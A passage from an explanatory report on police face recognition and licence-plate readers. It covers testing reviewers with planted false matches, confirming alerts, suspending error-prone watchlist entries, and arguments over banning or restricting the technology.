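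Planting known false matches in reviewers' ordinary work is meant to address two problems: their error rate is unknown, and they tend to miss mismatches when mismatches are rare. Airports do something similar by inserting pictures of guns and knives into X-ray images of real bags, and Houston's crime laboratory has slipped made-up cases into its analysts' ordinary work since 2015. The department would also need to plant some true matches, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting every match.

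Testing a reviewer with 50 planted wrong matches, at ten minutes each, would take only about eight hours. If he accepted 20 of them, his true rate of accepting wrong faces would probably lie between about 27 and 54 per cent, which is precise enough to show that he shouldn't be doing the job alone. The department must make sure that nobody acts on a planted match. It may not welcome the results, because a defence lawyer could ask for them.

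### Fixing records and alerts

For plate readers, the most useful addition to a visual check is to ask the agency that entered the record whether it is still current, as Roseville does. The FBI's rules for its national database already give that agency ten minutes to answer an urgent request, although an officer may lose the car in that time.

Calling to confirm matches might be less of a burden than it seems, because officers need to call only about cars they want to stop. The Los Angeles in-car cameras flagged almost 100 plates a day, but officers confirmed 498 plate matches in two months, 337 on stolen vehicles and 161 on vehicles that turned out not to be stolen. That is about eight calls a day for the whole city, though the number would be higher if officers failed to record many of their stops. A call helps only if the other agency has good records, and it might not have saved Joel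 Feder in Plymouth.

Sometimes the best remedy is to stop sending alerts for a watchlist entry that keeps producing false ones. Two women accounted for many of the false alerts that South Wales Police's software produced for female faces, because their generic features matched many people. Rite Aid's worst pictures caused the same problem on a larger scale. An agency could suspend any entry after five wrong alerts in a row. If a good entry's alerts are right at least half the time, the chance that its first five are all wrong is at most one in 32.

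Such a rule works only if staff record what happened. Rite Aid's employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3 per cent of the alerts from the Bronx picture, so it would have taken more than 160 alerts to collect five "Bad Match" entries. If an entry is suspended, police or shops may miss somebody they want. That is a small loss when nearly every alert is wrong, but a larger one if the entry concerns a kidnapped child, where police may reasonably accept many false alerts for each correct one. In that case, police could keep the alert on but forbid officers to draw their guns based on it alone.

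### Ban it or restrict it?

Supporters of a ban argue that all these safeguards depend on people who have often ignored simpler ones. Lesley wants a ban at every level of government, partly because she thinks the technology threatens privacy even when it is accurate. Ramis Wadood, an ACLU lawyer, welcomed the drop in Detroit's searches to nine but told BridgeDetroit that the number "should be zero". All nine probe images showed Black men. Detroit is a mostly Black city, but any mistakes would still harm Black men.

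A ban would also save departments the cost of examiners, supervisors, training and audits, but it can be hard to enforce. Detroit says it has spent nothing on face recognition since 2022, yet it can still ask the Michigan State Police to run searches for it. Lesley warns that cities with bans must watch for such workarounds.

In 2026 a Minnesota bill to ban government use of face recognition failed in committee along party lines, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives. The Michigan State Police argues that a ban would leave examiners to search through photographs by hand, which would be slow and expensive. But police would often skip that search and instead publish the picture and ask whether anyone recognises the person.

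A public appeal can also produce lookalikes, but callers who know the person well have an advantage over both software and examiners. Victoria Camille, who sits on Detroit's police oversight board, said that in a close community "we're all walking facial recognition". Public appeals work less well for a thief from another city or a victim nobody has reported missing. Identifying such people is among the best uses of a large gallery.

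Others would keep the technology but limit it. Jones (2026) argues in *The Face of Criminality* that abolition would give up considerable benefits, and recommends requiring a warrant for each search. The Policing Project's *Law Enforcement Use of Face Recognition Technology*, a checklist for state legislators, proposes a trial period in which the state evaluates benefits and harms. When the trial ended, police would have to stop using the technology unless the body that first authorised it renewed its approval.

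The Policing Project's approach seems better than a permanent ban or a permanent licence, at least for searches after serious crimes, where detectives have time to find other evidence. It would make police collect the figures that both sides now lack. Detroit police have used face recognition since 2017, but the department told BridgeDetroit it has no data on how often a search led to an arrest or conviction.
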